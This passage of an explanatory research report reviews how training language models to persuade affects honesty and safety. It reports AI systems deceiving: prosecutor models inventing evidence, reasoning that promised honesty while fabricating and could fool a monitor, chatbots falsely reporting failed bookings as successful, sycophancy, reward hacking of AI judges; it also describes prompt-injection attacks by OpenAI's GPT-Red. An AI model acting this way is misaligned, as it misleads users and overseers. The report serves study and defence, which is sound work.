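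The falsehoods may be a by-product of making so many claims, rather than the reason the models persuade. A model that has used up the best-known evidence has to use facts it knows less well. In support of this, the number of inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. Telling the larger Llama model to make up information also did not make it more persuasive. This second test is weak, though, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

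The number of claims can't explain all of the persuasion that the reward model added. Across the different instructions, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. With the reward model, the Llama models made 1.15 more claims per conversation, which at that rate would account for only about 0.35 of the 2.3 points they gained. The reward model probably also selected claims that suited the conversation better, or better ways of phrasing them.

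Hackenburg and colleagues estimated how persuasive an AI could be if someone combined the best model, instructions, personalisation and training. They used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive. These moved people by 15.9 points on average, compared with 9.4 across all conversations. Among people who were initially opposed, the average shift was 26.1 points. The 500 conversations averaged 22.5 claims, of which 30% were inaccurate, so each contained nearly seven inaccurate claims on average, compared with about one in a typical conversation.

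### Reinforcement learning against a simulated target

Reinforcement learning can go further than selection because it changes the persuader, which may then write replies it would rarely have written before. But training requires new conversations after each round of changes, and using paid volunteers for all of them would be slow and expensive. Researchers therefore usually train the persuader against a simulated target, like the juror in the Old Bailey games.

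Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, base their reward on Bayesian persuasion, a theory from economics about how someone can influence a perfectly rational listener just by choosing what information to reveal. The economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow, who developed the theory, illustrate it with a prosecutor and a judge. Suppose 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts when guilt is at least 50% likely. With no further evidence, the judge convicts nobody. The prosecutor then commits to an investigation that will point to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Half of these 60 defendants are guilty, so the judge convicts them all, despite knowing how the investigation works and that only 30 defendants are guilty.

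The persuader's gain in this theory is its payoff from the listener's final choice minus the payoff it could have expected from the listener's starting belief. Cheng and You use this gain as the reward, so the persuader gets a higher reward the further a simulated listener moves towards its claim. They trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on this reward and found that it became significantly more persuasive, comparable to much larger models. The improvement also carried over to other simulated listeners. Unlike the prosecutor in the theory, the trained model doesn't have to report evidence honestly.

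### Why it helps to reward each turn

A reward that arrives only at the end of a long conversation gives the persuader little guidance. If the target agrees, every message gets credit, including any that made things worse. The learning algorithm also runs the same scenario several times and reinforces the messages from the runs that did better than average. If all of the runs end without a decision, they may all earn the same reward, in which case the model learns nothing from them.

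Liu and colleagues addressed this by rewarding the persuader after every turn. Their hidden questions cover whether the person is open to the proposal, whether the persuader has understood the person's worries, and whether it is being persuasive. The answers are combined into a belief score B, from −1 (no to every question, with certainty) to 1 (yes to every question, with certainty). The reward for turn t is (B_t − B_{t−1})/2, half the change in B since the previous turn.

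For example, suppose B starts at −0.8 and goes to −0.6, then 0.2, then 0.1. The rewards for the three turns are 0.1, 0.4 and −0.05. They sum to 0.45, half the total change from −0.8 to 0.1, so the persuader can't get more reward just by prolonging the conversation. The algorithm credits each message with the rewards from that turn onwards, so the third message gets a small penalty even though the conversation as a whole went well.

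The targets in this project are harder to win over than a typical role-played character. In one scenario, a hospital executive must get the head of critical care to give up a treatment protocol he helped develop. According to his hidden profile, he never disclosed two complications linked to the protocol, and any hint of an administrative motive will make him more stubborn. But the executive's strongest real argument is an administrative one, that the hospital could lose its status as a top-level trauma centre.

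Liu and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters and tested it on 120 new scenarios. They compared it with five models that had the same instructions but no persuasion training, and with versions of their own model trained on only part of the reward.

| Persuader | Conversations that ended in full acceptance |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, the best of the five models without persuasion training | 25.8% |
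| Trained on changes at each turn only | 19.2% |
| Trained on the final decision only | 24.2% |
| Trained on the final decision and a judging model's score for strategy | 35.8% |
| Trained on all three | 52.5% |

The per-turn reward raised full acceptance from 35.8% to 52.5%, but only when combined with a reward for the outcome. On its own, the persuader it produced made people more receptive without getting them to commit, and 37.5% of its conversations ended in conditional acceptance. With double the weight on the per-turn reward, the persuader moved the target's beliefs just as far, but full acceptance reached only 30.0%.

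Most of the improvement came from conversations that would otherwise have ended undecided. Compared with the version trained on the outcome and strategy alone, the share that ended undecided fell from 39.2% to 17.5%, while rejections rose from about 4% to 9.2%.

This result doesn't show that a tiny trained model can out-argue the best AI available, because none of the five models in the comparison was its developer's most capable at the time. The test also partly measures how well a model follows advice. Liu and colleagues instructed every persuader to ask questions first and make proposals later, and the judging model's score rewarded this too. About 80% of their trained model's opening messages asked about the target's concerns, but given the instructions and scoring, that is weak evidence that the model learned the approach by itself, as they describe.

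### Do the gains carry over to people?

A persuader trained against a model learns what works on that model, so Liu and colleagues also tried theirs on two models not used in training. It won full acceptance in 75% of scenarios against GPT-5.6 Luna and 45% against Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 52% against the model it trained on. This shows that it hadn't just learned to exploit a quirk of one model. It could still be exploiting something that many models share and people don't, and the researchers had not tested it on people.

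*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. The study used 3,016 pairs of replies from r/ChangeMyView, where people post an opinion and publicly mark the replies that changed their mind. In each pair, one reply had changed the poster's view and the other had not. Eight models played the poster and judged each reply separately. They were wrong between 41% and 46% of the time, while random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. Their scores on Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match, were between 0.079 and 0.178.

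Both people and the models favoured longer replies and replies with links to sources. But people were more likely to change their minds when a reply raised new points or used confident language, while the models preferred replies that stayed close to the original post. The models also gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. Because the models agreed with one another considerably more than with people, a persuader's success against several of them is weaker evidence about people than it seems.

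Simulated training may still be useful despite these results. Chen and colleagues tested reactions to a single reply, and a target given a detailed profile and a longer conversation might behave more realistically. The task is also hard, since a person reading the same discussions might often fail to guess which reply had changed a stranger's mind. Some replies that the poster didn't mark may also have had a small effect.

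Cheng and You checked their simulated listener more directly by asking 45 volunteers to read 149 conversations and judge how its position had changed. The volunteers' ratings indicated that the changes were mostly reasonable in direction and size. This is reassuring about obvious failures, but readers can find a change of mind plausible without being open to the same argument themselves. Cheng and You also cite an earlier finding by Anthropic researchers that models' persuasiveness scores did not match human judgements well.

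The two kinds of experiment may even produce conflicting results about what works. The persuader trained by Liu and colleagues draws out the target's concerns before making its case. This resembles deep canvassing, which was the least effective of the eight strategies that Hackenburg and colleagues tried on people. The comparison is loose, because the first project was about agreeing to a specific request and the second about political opinions, and asking about someone's worries could well be more useful for the first. Still, it shows how a persuader could become very good at a technique that does little to persuade people.

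The reward model in the *Science* study, which was trained on records of how real people responded, did improve persuasion of real people. So models can learn to predict human reactions to some extent, but they seem to need human data. For anyone who wants to influence people, a large set of such records is probably more useful than a model trained only by persuading other models.

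## Does rewarding persuasion teach a model to deceive?

Rewarding persuasion often teaches a model to deceive when the reward counts only success. In the Old Bailey games, training small models to shift a juror's belief raised the number of facts they invented from about one per game to more than six, even though they were instructed to be honest. Penalizing dishonest tactics cut their use by more than half, but training then improved the models' persuasiveness much less. Similar side effects appear when developers train models to win approval or make sales, and one such case reached ChatGPT's users in 2025. Most of the other evidence comes from small models and simulated targets.

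### Invented evidence at the Old Bailey

Wei and colleagues chose old trials because each one comes with a fixed list of evidence. Any witness in these games who isn't on the list is invented, whereas checking a surprising claim in an open debate about tax policy can take a long time. The researchers trained the prosecutors on 1,121 of the games and kept 100 for testing. Another model then compared each transcript with the evidence list and counted the fabrications. It included only specific new facts, such as a named person, document, date or sum of money, and not overblown conclusions from real evidence.

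The results depended on how hard the juror was to convince. A neutral juror started at a 0.5 probability of guilt, while a stubborn one started at 0.1 and had instructions to demand overwhelming proof. Against the stubborn juror, training raised the average belief shift from 0.49 to 0.86 for a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, and from 0.37 to 0.86 for one with 8 billion. Both ended up close to the largest possible shift, 0.9. They invented evidence in nearly every game against this juror, compared with 73% of games after training against the neutral one.

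One trial concerned two men accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. A constable had found the clothes under a bed in their lodgings. After the trained prosecutor's first speech, the juror put the probability of guilt at 0.45 and noted that there was no eyewitness or confession. In the next round, the prosecutor cited a confession in one defendant's handwriting and surveillance video from a pub. Neither was on the evidence list, and the trials in the collection all date from 1913 or earlier, before surveillance video existed.

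Other dishonest tactics also became more common. Wei and colleagues divided the 11 tactics they had forbidden into distortion, such as misquoting a witness, and coercion, such as telling the juror what probability to report. The average number of different forbidden tactics per game rose by more than 25%. The trained models also invented more facts in two settings they had not trained on, house sales and nutrition advice.

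### Why the reward favours fabrication

The juror had no reason to doubt an invented confession, because it had been told that the prosecutor might leave things out but that "the evidence they do reveal is always true". There was no defence lawyer to object. The game therefore made lying easier than in a real court, and the rise from one fabrication to six may be larger than it would be against a target who can check. But many online conversations also lack these checks, and in the contest with expert persuaders, people were very poor at noticing which persuaders had told them falsehoods.

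The reward calculation shows how training teaches a model to deceive. Suppose the prosecutor argues the same case twice. An honest argument moves the juror by 0.50, and a dishonest one that uses three forbidden tactics moves the juror by 0.86. Ignoring the small bonus for formatting, the reward for each argument equals the shift.

The learning algorithm reinforces attempts that score above the average for the same case, here 0.68. Training therefore makes the dishonest argument more likely and the honest one less likely, even though the honest one persuaded the juror quite well. This happens even if nobody rewards lying itself, as long as lying works slightly better and isn't penalized.

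Wei and colleagues tested a penalty of 0.3 for each forbidden tactic the prosecutor used. The dishonest argument used three, so its reward falls to 0.86 − (3 × 0.3) = −0.04. The average of the two attempts falls to 0.23, and training favours the honest argument instead, which earns 0.50.

| Argument | Belief shift | Penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Dishonest, one forbidden tactic | 0.86 | 0.3 | 0.56 |
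| Dishonest, two forbidden tactics | 0.86 | 0.6 | 0.26 |
| Dishonest, three forbidden tactics | 0.86 | 0.9 | −0.04 |

The second row shows a weakness of this penalty. A prosecutor that can get the same result with a single forbidden tactic still does better by cheating, because the lie gains 0.36 and the penalty is only 0.3. The penalty also counts each tactic only once per game, so after inventing one witness, the prosecutor can invent five more without losing any more reward.

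Rewarding persuasion seems to leave room for honest arguments too. Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 conversations, adjusting for the strength of each case, the model and its instructions. The tactics most strongly associated with larger shifts in the juror's belief included misrepresenting evidence, telling the juror what to believe and giving false information. Some permitted tactics, including plain logical argument, were also associated with larger shifts. These are correlations, and a prosecutor may change several things at once when it starts to lie.

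### Did the models know they were lying?

A fabrication is deception only if it is deliberate. A model might instead lose track of the evidence list and state something false by mistake, which researchers call hallucination. To separate the two, Wei and colleagues collected invented claims from three stages of training and asked the models in two ways whether each claim was a fact about the case. In the direct version, the model saw the case and the evidence but had no argument to win. In the other, it was back in its role as prosecutor, just before it had made the claim, and the judge interrupted with a question that it had to answer truthfully.

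The researchers treated a fabrication as deception if the model recognised the claim as false, and as hallucination if it accepted the claim as true. They found both. Fabrications from later in training were easier to recognise as false, presumably because they were more blatant. But models got worse at recognising the same set of fabrications as training went on. Models also made more mistakes in the prosecutor's role than when asked directly.

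This test relies on the model's own answers to the judge, a weakness that is hard to avoid. A prosecutor trained to win may tell the judge that a false claim is true for the same reason it told the juror so. The higher error rate in the prosecutor's role could reflect more lying, more confusion or both. The direct question gives the model less reason to lie, so errors there are better evidence of confusion.

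In a later experiment, Wei and colleagues trained models to recognise fabricated claims while they were learning to persuade. The models became almost perfect at recognising them, even in the prosecutor's role, but used forbidden tactics about as often as before. If confusion had been the main cause, better recognition should have reduced their use more, so it seems a model can recognise that a claim is false and still make it.

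### Which remedies worked, and what they cost

Instructing the models was the easiest remedy and one of the least effective. Wei and colleagues gave the prosecutor definitions of every permitted and forbidden tactic. Before any reinforcement learning, this reduced the number of forbidden tactics per game by 6% for the smaller model and 14% for the larger. Training the models to imitate honest arguments reduced it further, by up to 45% when the examples came from OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. But when the researchers then rewarded the models only for shifting beliefs, the models quickly returned to forbidden tactics, though those that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini remained somewhat more honest.

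In one game, the prosecutor's written reasoning included a promise to make "no false claims or misrepresentation". Its argument then relied on a threatening letter that was not in the evidence, and gave a date for the letter and a history of where it had been kept. A monitor that read only the reasoning could have concluded that the model was following the rules.

Penalties worked better because they changed what training rewarded.

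| Reward and preparation | Change in forbidden tactics per game | Change in belief shift |
|---|---|---|
| Belief shift alone | Up by more than 25% | +76% (smaller model), +132% (larger) |
| Belief shift with penalty | −56.7%, −55.3% | +27.3%, +26.0% |
| Belief shift with penalty, after imitating honest arguments from GPT-5.4-mini | −72.1%, −60.5% | +31.0%, +48.5% |

(The models with penalties also had fuller instructions and trained for longer, so the comparison with the first row is rough.)

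The penalised models still became more persuasive, but they gave up much of the gain. If a model starts with an average shift of 0.49, a 27% increase takes it to about 0.62, which is 0.24 below the 0.86 reached without the penalty. That loss matters to a company that wants sales, but a company that wants honest persuasion would not want all of the 0.24 back, because some of it came from invented evidence.

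In the trial over the sailor's clothes, a model trained with honest examples and penalties relied on the evidence it had: the clothes under the bed, the locked room and the defendants' denials. The juror's belief in their guilt rose more slowly than it did with deceptive persuasion, from 0.1 to 0.35 after the first speech and to 0.82 after the second, which was enough to convict.

The penalties reduced coercion more than distortion, possibly because a judging model can easily spot a phrase such as "you must find him guilty", while catching a subtle misquotation requires careful comparison with the evidence. The same judging model applied the penalties and measured the improvement, so a prosecutor could learn to evade detection and seem more honest than it was. In a check of 30 transcripts, including some from penalised models, human reviewers agreed with 95% of the judging model's verdicts.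 That is reassuring, though the sample is small and the reviewers saw the model's verdicts before giving their own.

In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce deception by measuring what the target ended up believing. In their main task, a seller tries to get a buyer to view a house, and the buyer has beliefs about five features, such as whether there is a garage. Their measure is the change in the total error of the buyer's beliefs from before the conversation to after it, divided by the number of messages the seller sent.

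Suppose a house has no garage, and the buyer first thinks there is a 50% chance that it has one. If the seller raises this estimate to 90%, the buyer's error grows from 0.5 to 0.9. If the seller admits there is no garage and the estimate falls to 10%, the error shrinks to 0.1. This measure can detect a misleading hint or omission even when every sentence is true. On 60 dialogues, it matched people's ratings of deceptiveness better than four other measures did, with a correlation of 0.79. It doesn't show whether the seller intended to mislead, so it can't distinguish deception from an honest mistake.

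The researchers then rewarded a Llama model with 8 billion parameters for keeping the buyer's beliefs accurate. On a scale from 0 to 1, its deception score was 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the standard chat version of the same model. Its task score was 0.40, compared with 0.53. That loss of about a quarter would matter to a business, though Abdulhai and colleagues describe it as no significant sacrifice. Imitating a filtered set of dialogues gave a better balance, with a deception score of 0.25 and a task score of 0.52.

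When Abdulhai and colleagues trained the seller only to succeed at the task, its deception score barely changed, from 0.42 to 0.44. This seems to contradict the Old Bailey findings, but the seller's task score fell from 0.52 to 0.40, so the result is weak evidence about what happens when such training succeeds.

### Deception as a side effect of seeking approval

A model can learn to mislead people even when its developers aren't trying to make it persuasive. Chatbot companies collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users, which can serve as a reward in training. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They took a safety-trained Llama model and repeatedly retrained it on the simulated users' ratings.

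In one scenario, a user asked the chatbot to book a trip, but the booking system returned an error that only the chatbot could see. Users tended to give bad ratings when they heard about the error, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another scenario, users talked about problems such as drug use, and some rated the chatbot highly if it encouraged them. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage them, while it gave everyone else sensible advice. A test that averaged over all users could easily miss such behaviour, and standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly failed to detect it.

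Williams and colleagues also tried filtering out harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking scenario the chatbot found a subtler way to avoid bad ratings. It stopped lying about bookings and began to talk users out of making them, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

These experiments used models that are now old, and the researchers gave the simulated users their tendency to reward bad behaviour. The experiments show what training can do if some people reward a chatbot for behaving badly, but not how many real people do so.

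A related problem soon appeared with real users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

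The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI did not isolate the effect of the ratings, so the case is weaker evidence about cause than a controlled experiment. Flattery is not always deceptive, but it comes closer to manipulation when it wins someone's approval by discouraging them from reconsidering a bad decision.

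It is easier to establish that OpenAI's tests failed. The automated test results generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' response. That response was a poor safeguard because the training had rewarded much the same thing. OpenAI later said that it would treat problems such as deception as grounds to block a release. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

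### Deception as a side effect of competing for customers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to compete for simulated buyers, voters and social media users. They had 20 simulated people compare two versions of a message, then trained the model on the version most of them preferred. In a second method, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. They instructed the model to stay truthful.

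The reported results sound alarming when given as relative changes. For example, a 7.5% gain in social media engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. The absolute rates are much smaller. This table shows the results of the second method.

| Task and model | Messages with false or misleading content, before | After | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.91% | 1.27% | +39.6% |
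| Sales, Llama | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14.0% |
| Elections, Qwen | 5.70% | 7.23% | +26.8% |
| Elections, Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26.2% |
| Social media, Qwen | 1.66% | 4.79% | +188.6% |
| Social media, Llama | 7.78% | 5.53% | −28.9% |

The direction is fairly consistent, but one of the six rates fell. Rare or minor falsehoods can still do harm when a model writes millions of messages. In one sales pitch, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, though the product description gave no material.

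Falsehoods don't seem to explain most of the commercial gain. With the second method, the Llama model's sales pitches beat those of the untrained version about 56% of the time, while the share that misrepresented the product rose by only a third of a percentage point. In El and Zou's test with human readers, people preferred the trained model's product descriptions to the untrained version's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). This suggests that some of what a model learns from simulated buyers also works on real people, at least when they state a preference between two short texts.

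These models learned far less dishonesty than the Old Bailey prosecutors did. The prosecutors had three rounds to persuade a juror who asked for stronger proof, and an invented fact could decide the case. A seller of a watch case has less to gain from a lie. How much deception a reward teaches probably depends on how much a lie would help and how likely the target is to catch it. The *Science* experiments fit this pattern, since the more persuasive models were less accurate without being rewarded for falsehood.

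### Companies already train models this way

Researchers who train models to persuade often argue that companies will do so anyway, so someone should study the consequences. Companies already train such models. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a model on past advertising results so that its text would attract more clicks. In a ten-week trial with about 35,000 advertisers in early 2024, those given this model had a 6.7% higher click-through rate than those given a model trained only to imitate good adverts. The main analysis measured clicks, views, and the number of adverts and variations created, but not accuracy.

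*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) describes a sales chatbot called Javo that learned from 4.6 million commercial conversations. Part of its training favoured replies followed by a sign of progress, such as a booking, over replies followed by the customer leaving. In a trial on 100 websites with 14.8 million visitors, revenue per visitor was 10% higher with Javo than with no chatbot. Among visitors who used the chat, Javo's conversion rate was 21.6% higher than that of a leading general-purpose model with the same tools and instructions.

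Javo may be a counterexample to the idea that sales training produces deception, since its unsupported product claims stayed within a limit set before the trial. But its developers had also trained it to make only claims found in the shop's catalogue, and a filter checked prices, discounts and policies before customers saw them. The result is therefore better evidence that safeguards can work alongside sales training than that the training is harmless by itself. It also comes from the company that makes Javo, and false claims could have increased without exceeding the limit.

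These commercial cases matter because the controlled evidence of deception comes from much smaller systems. Wei and colleagues tested models with up to 14 billion parameters, and Williams and colleagues tested models with up to 27 billion. Larger models may be better at finding honest arguments, or at telling lies that a judging model misses. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 fabricated supplier bids while earning a record balance in a simulated vending machine business. So a leading model can also deceive in pursuit of profit, though this test doesn't show whether persuasion training would make it more deceptive.

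The argument from commercial practice is a good reason to study side effects and remedies. A company that rewards sales could adopt a penalty like the one in the Old Bailey games, and would benefit from knowing that the effect of instructions alone may not last through training. It is a weaker reason to build a persuader stronger than those companies already have, or to make one deceptive on purpose, because neither is needed to find out whether ordinary sales training encourages lying. Tests on the companies' own models would answer that question more directly, but outsiders rarely have the necessary access or data.

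Publishing a warning doesn't ensure that companies act on it. Williams and colleagues described the danger of training on users' ratings in November 2024, about five months before OpenAI released its sycophantic update without a test for sycophancy.

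## What do defenders gain from building attackers and deceptive models?

The clearest gain so far is in protecting AI models from attack. OpenAI trained an attacker called GPT-Red, and a model that practised against it became much better at ignoring malicious instructions hidden in emails and web pages. Researchers have also deliberately built deceptive models, which have shown that some lie detectors work much worse than easier tests suggested. Other defences needed neither a trained attacker nor a deceptive model, because ordinary models with the right instructions could supply the arguments.

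### An attacker that trains against its defenders

GPT-Red tries to persuade models, not people. An assistant that reads email or browses the web for someone also reads text from strangers, and that text may contain instructions meant to take control of the assistant. Security researchers call this prompt injection. For example, a stranger could send an email that instructs the assistant to upload its user's private files.

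*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained the attacker through self-play, in which two sides improve by competing. Each round starts with an ordinary task for the defender, such as searching a set of files, and a harmful goal for GPT-Red. GPT-Red can change one piece of untrusted content that the defender will read. It tries drafts on the defender, revises them based on the results and submits a final version. If the attack breaks the rules, for instance by altering something a real outsider couldn't reach, GPT-Red gets no reward. Otherwise, GPT-Red gets a reward when the defender carries out the harmful goal, and the defender gets one when it resists and finishes its original task. Reinforcement learning then updates both models.

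The defender has to finish its task because a model that refused to open any email would be safe but useless. Competition also keeps the training useful, since GPT-Red has to find a new kind of attack whenever the defender learns to block an old one. Early versions that faced a single defender kept repeating a narrow set of attacks, so OpenAI added more defenders with different weaknesses. It built GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and used about as much computing power as it uses for reinforcement learning on a commercial model.

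OpenAI tested its attacker, GPT-Red, in a copy of a 2025 red-teaming competition whose scenarios GPT-Red had not trained on. It succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers, according to OpenAI's July announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026). It also defeated an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order.

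OpenAI keeps GPT-Red for internal use and trained GPT-5.6 on its attacks. OpenAI's hardest test uses direct prompt injections, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions. GPT-5.6 failed this test a sixth as often as OpenAI's best model of four months earlier. It failed on 0.05% of the direct injections that GPT-Red wrote. In the competition scenarios, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attacks on it succeeded. OpenAI found no loss of general ability.

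Most of these figures come from attacks by GPT-Red, so they could partly reflect training against one attacker's methods. But GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack that people had written for the 2025 competition, although those people were attacking older models and could not adapt to this one. Wallace and colleagues also tested it on whole types of task, and on the strongest half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks, that they had kept out of its training. It resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these held-out tests, and 89% in the best. Some of the remaining failures may be scoring errors, but prompt injection is clearly not solved.

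### What a prompted attacker would have found

GPT-Red was expensive, so it matters how much OpenAI could have learned by instructing GPT-5.5 to attack instead. With one attempt and no chance to test drafts, GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human red-teamers. It did much better when it could test its drafts, though still not as well as GPT-Red. In a separate exercise, GPT-5.5 and GPT-Red tried to extract data from a coding agent in ten scenarios. They made similar progress on the easy ones, but GPT-5.5 stalled after that while GPT-Red kept finding new attacks.

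Prompting would therefore have shown that the earlier models were vulnerable, but it would probably have missed some of the harder weaknesses and would have given the defenders worse practice. In a smaller experiment, Wallace and colleagues trained defenders against three attackers: a prompted model, a prompted model that could test its drafts, and a model that learned through self-play. The defenders that faced the self-play attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust. This is better evidence for training an attacker than GPT-5.6's record, because GPT-5.6 differs from earlier OpenAI models in many other ways.

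Wallace and colleagues think records of past attacks are a poor substitute for a trained attacker, because there are too few of them and models soon overfit to their patterns. OpenAI also gave its attacker, GPT-Red, some training in talking models into giving dangerous advice, but the gains it measured in GPT-5.6 concern prompt injections. An attacker without this extra skill might have protected GPT-5.6 just as well.

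GPT-Red still has gaps. It has had less practice with images, requests for forbidden content, and attacks that develop over several turns of conversation. Wallace and colleagues accept that people may think of kinds of attack that it misses. But it finds problems that OpenAI had not trained its models to handle. Cross (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* that in September OpenAI disclosed injections that spread between simulated agents like a computer worm. OpenAI had seen no effect outside the simulations and planned to train future models against the problem.

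### Models that are harder to talk out of the truth

A persuader can also mislead a model with ordinary arguments or just by expressing doubt. Llama 3.1 70B answered 73% of a set of trivia questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 40% after a user disagreed and asked whether it was sure.

*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* tries to fix this without making the model stubborn. Two small models discuss a trivia question, and at each turn the researchers generate several possible replies. They instruct the model to argue from logic, emotion or credibility when it is persuading, and to be accepting or resistant when it is listening. This produces a tree of possible conversations. A reply y earns one point if its answer is correct, plus the scores of all the replies y′ that directly follow it:

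s(y) = correct(y) + Σ s(y′)

Suppose one model answers that Canberra is the capital of Australia and the other argues for Sydney. If the first model switches to Sydney, the two agree, the conversation ends and the reply scores 0. If it keeps Canberra, and both of the possible next replies accept Canberra, its reply scores 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Training makes the higher-scoring reply more likely. If the model had started with Sydney, the same scoring would have favoured changing its answer. Examples where the model should keep its answer were more common, so the researchers balanced the two kinds.

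| Training of Llama 3.1 70B | How often it adopted misinformation | Trivia accuracy before a challenge | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 73.1% | 40.1% |
| To accept persuasion only | 85.8% | 65.2% | 55.7% |
| To resist persuasion only | 15.1% | 43.9% | 43.5% |
| Both | 22.7% | 73.2% | 73.4% |

The model trained to resist did best against misinformation, but it also got far fewer trivia questions right in the first place, though this varied greatly between training runs. In tests with an equal mix of good and bad arguments, training on both raised average accuracy across three models from 48.9% to 63.9%, so the models were still wrong in more than a third of cases.

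The trained model changed its answer mostly when it gave the alternative a high probability and its own answer a low one. The change depended on how plausible the two answers were, and very little on how confident the other side sounded. This is sensible, but it offers less protection on subjects where the model has little knowledge, because a falsehood may seem as plausible as the truth. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs*, six models were much easier to mislead about medical research than about general knowledge.

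The same project tried training models on conversations in which persuasion had worked. After training, GPT-4o-mini resisted false arguments in 98.6% of cases, and Mistral 7B improved from 35.7% to 79.3%. The Llama models stayed below 14%, even after training on their own failures. These scores count only how often a model keeps a correct answer, so a model that never changed its answer would score 100%. They can't show whether the improved models had also become too resistant to valid arguments.

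Neither project trained a persuader. The first used prompted models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and their conversations still improved a model with 70 billion. The second had GPT-4o write the misleading messages. An even simpler fix, asking the target to state how confident it was, made models give in sooner. Prompted persuaders were enough to produce useful defences for models, but a chatbot's users can't be retrained in this way.

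They don't show how the defences would hold up against a persuader trained to win. OpenAI's experiments suggest that the defences might do worse, because defenders that practised against prompted attackers ended up weaker. Researchers could test this by training a small persuader to argue only about trivia, which would be of little use to a propagandist.

### When persuasive debaters help a judge

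Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a safety method in 2018. Two AI models argue for different answers, and a less capable judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides who is right. Each debater gains by exposing the other's errors, so researchers hope the truth will be easier to defend than a lie. If it is, more persuasive debaters could help people supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

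*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 2024 experiment that supports this hope. The debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, and making them more persuasive led to more accurate judgments. The researchers made them more persuasive by having them write several arguments and selecting the most convincing, so even this result didn't require a model trained to persuade. In later tests without a hidden text, debate did not consistently do better than asking the judge directly.

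Carro and colleagues had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological subjects, with no special training and no hidden text. Human judges chose between a true and a false statement, read the debate, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single AI adviser, which argued for the true statement half the time, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change. Debate seems to help, but 57.6% is a modest score when guessing would be right about half the time.

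AI judges gave mixed results. In one set of tests, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also let panels of AI judges discuss their verdicts. When the judges were copies of the same model, a minority with the right answer gave in more often than a minority with the wrong one, which suggests that the truth doesn't automatically have the advantage. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models argue more persuasively for positions that match their own beliefs, which helps only when those beliefs are correct.

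Prompting models to debate doesn't reveal what happens when training rewards them for winning. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested this on mathematics problems. One Gemini model wrote solutions and a weaker one judged them without an answer key. When the solver was rewarded only for satisfying the judge, it learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, a problem called reward hacking. The researchers then trained the same model to act as a critic too. If six of the judge's eight verdicts favoured the solution, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

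Adding the critic raised the solver's best accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training with an answer key reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Accuracy also held up as training continued, whereas it declined without a critic. This is more useful than the higher peak because, on tasks with no answer key, developers can't measure accuracy and so don't know when to stop training.

The benefit depended on restraining the critic. In early trials, its critiques grew much longer and it won almost every time, because the judge favoured long text. Limiting critiques to at most 150 words prevented this, but also left the critic less room to explain real errors. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar project in which the solver improved but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. As in the Old Bailey games, rewarding only winning encouraged misleading arguments.

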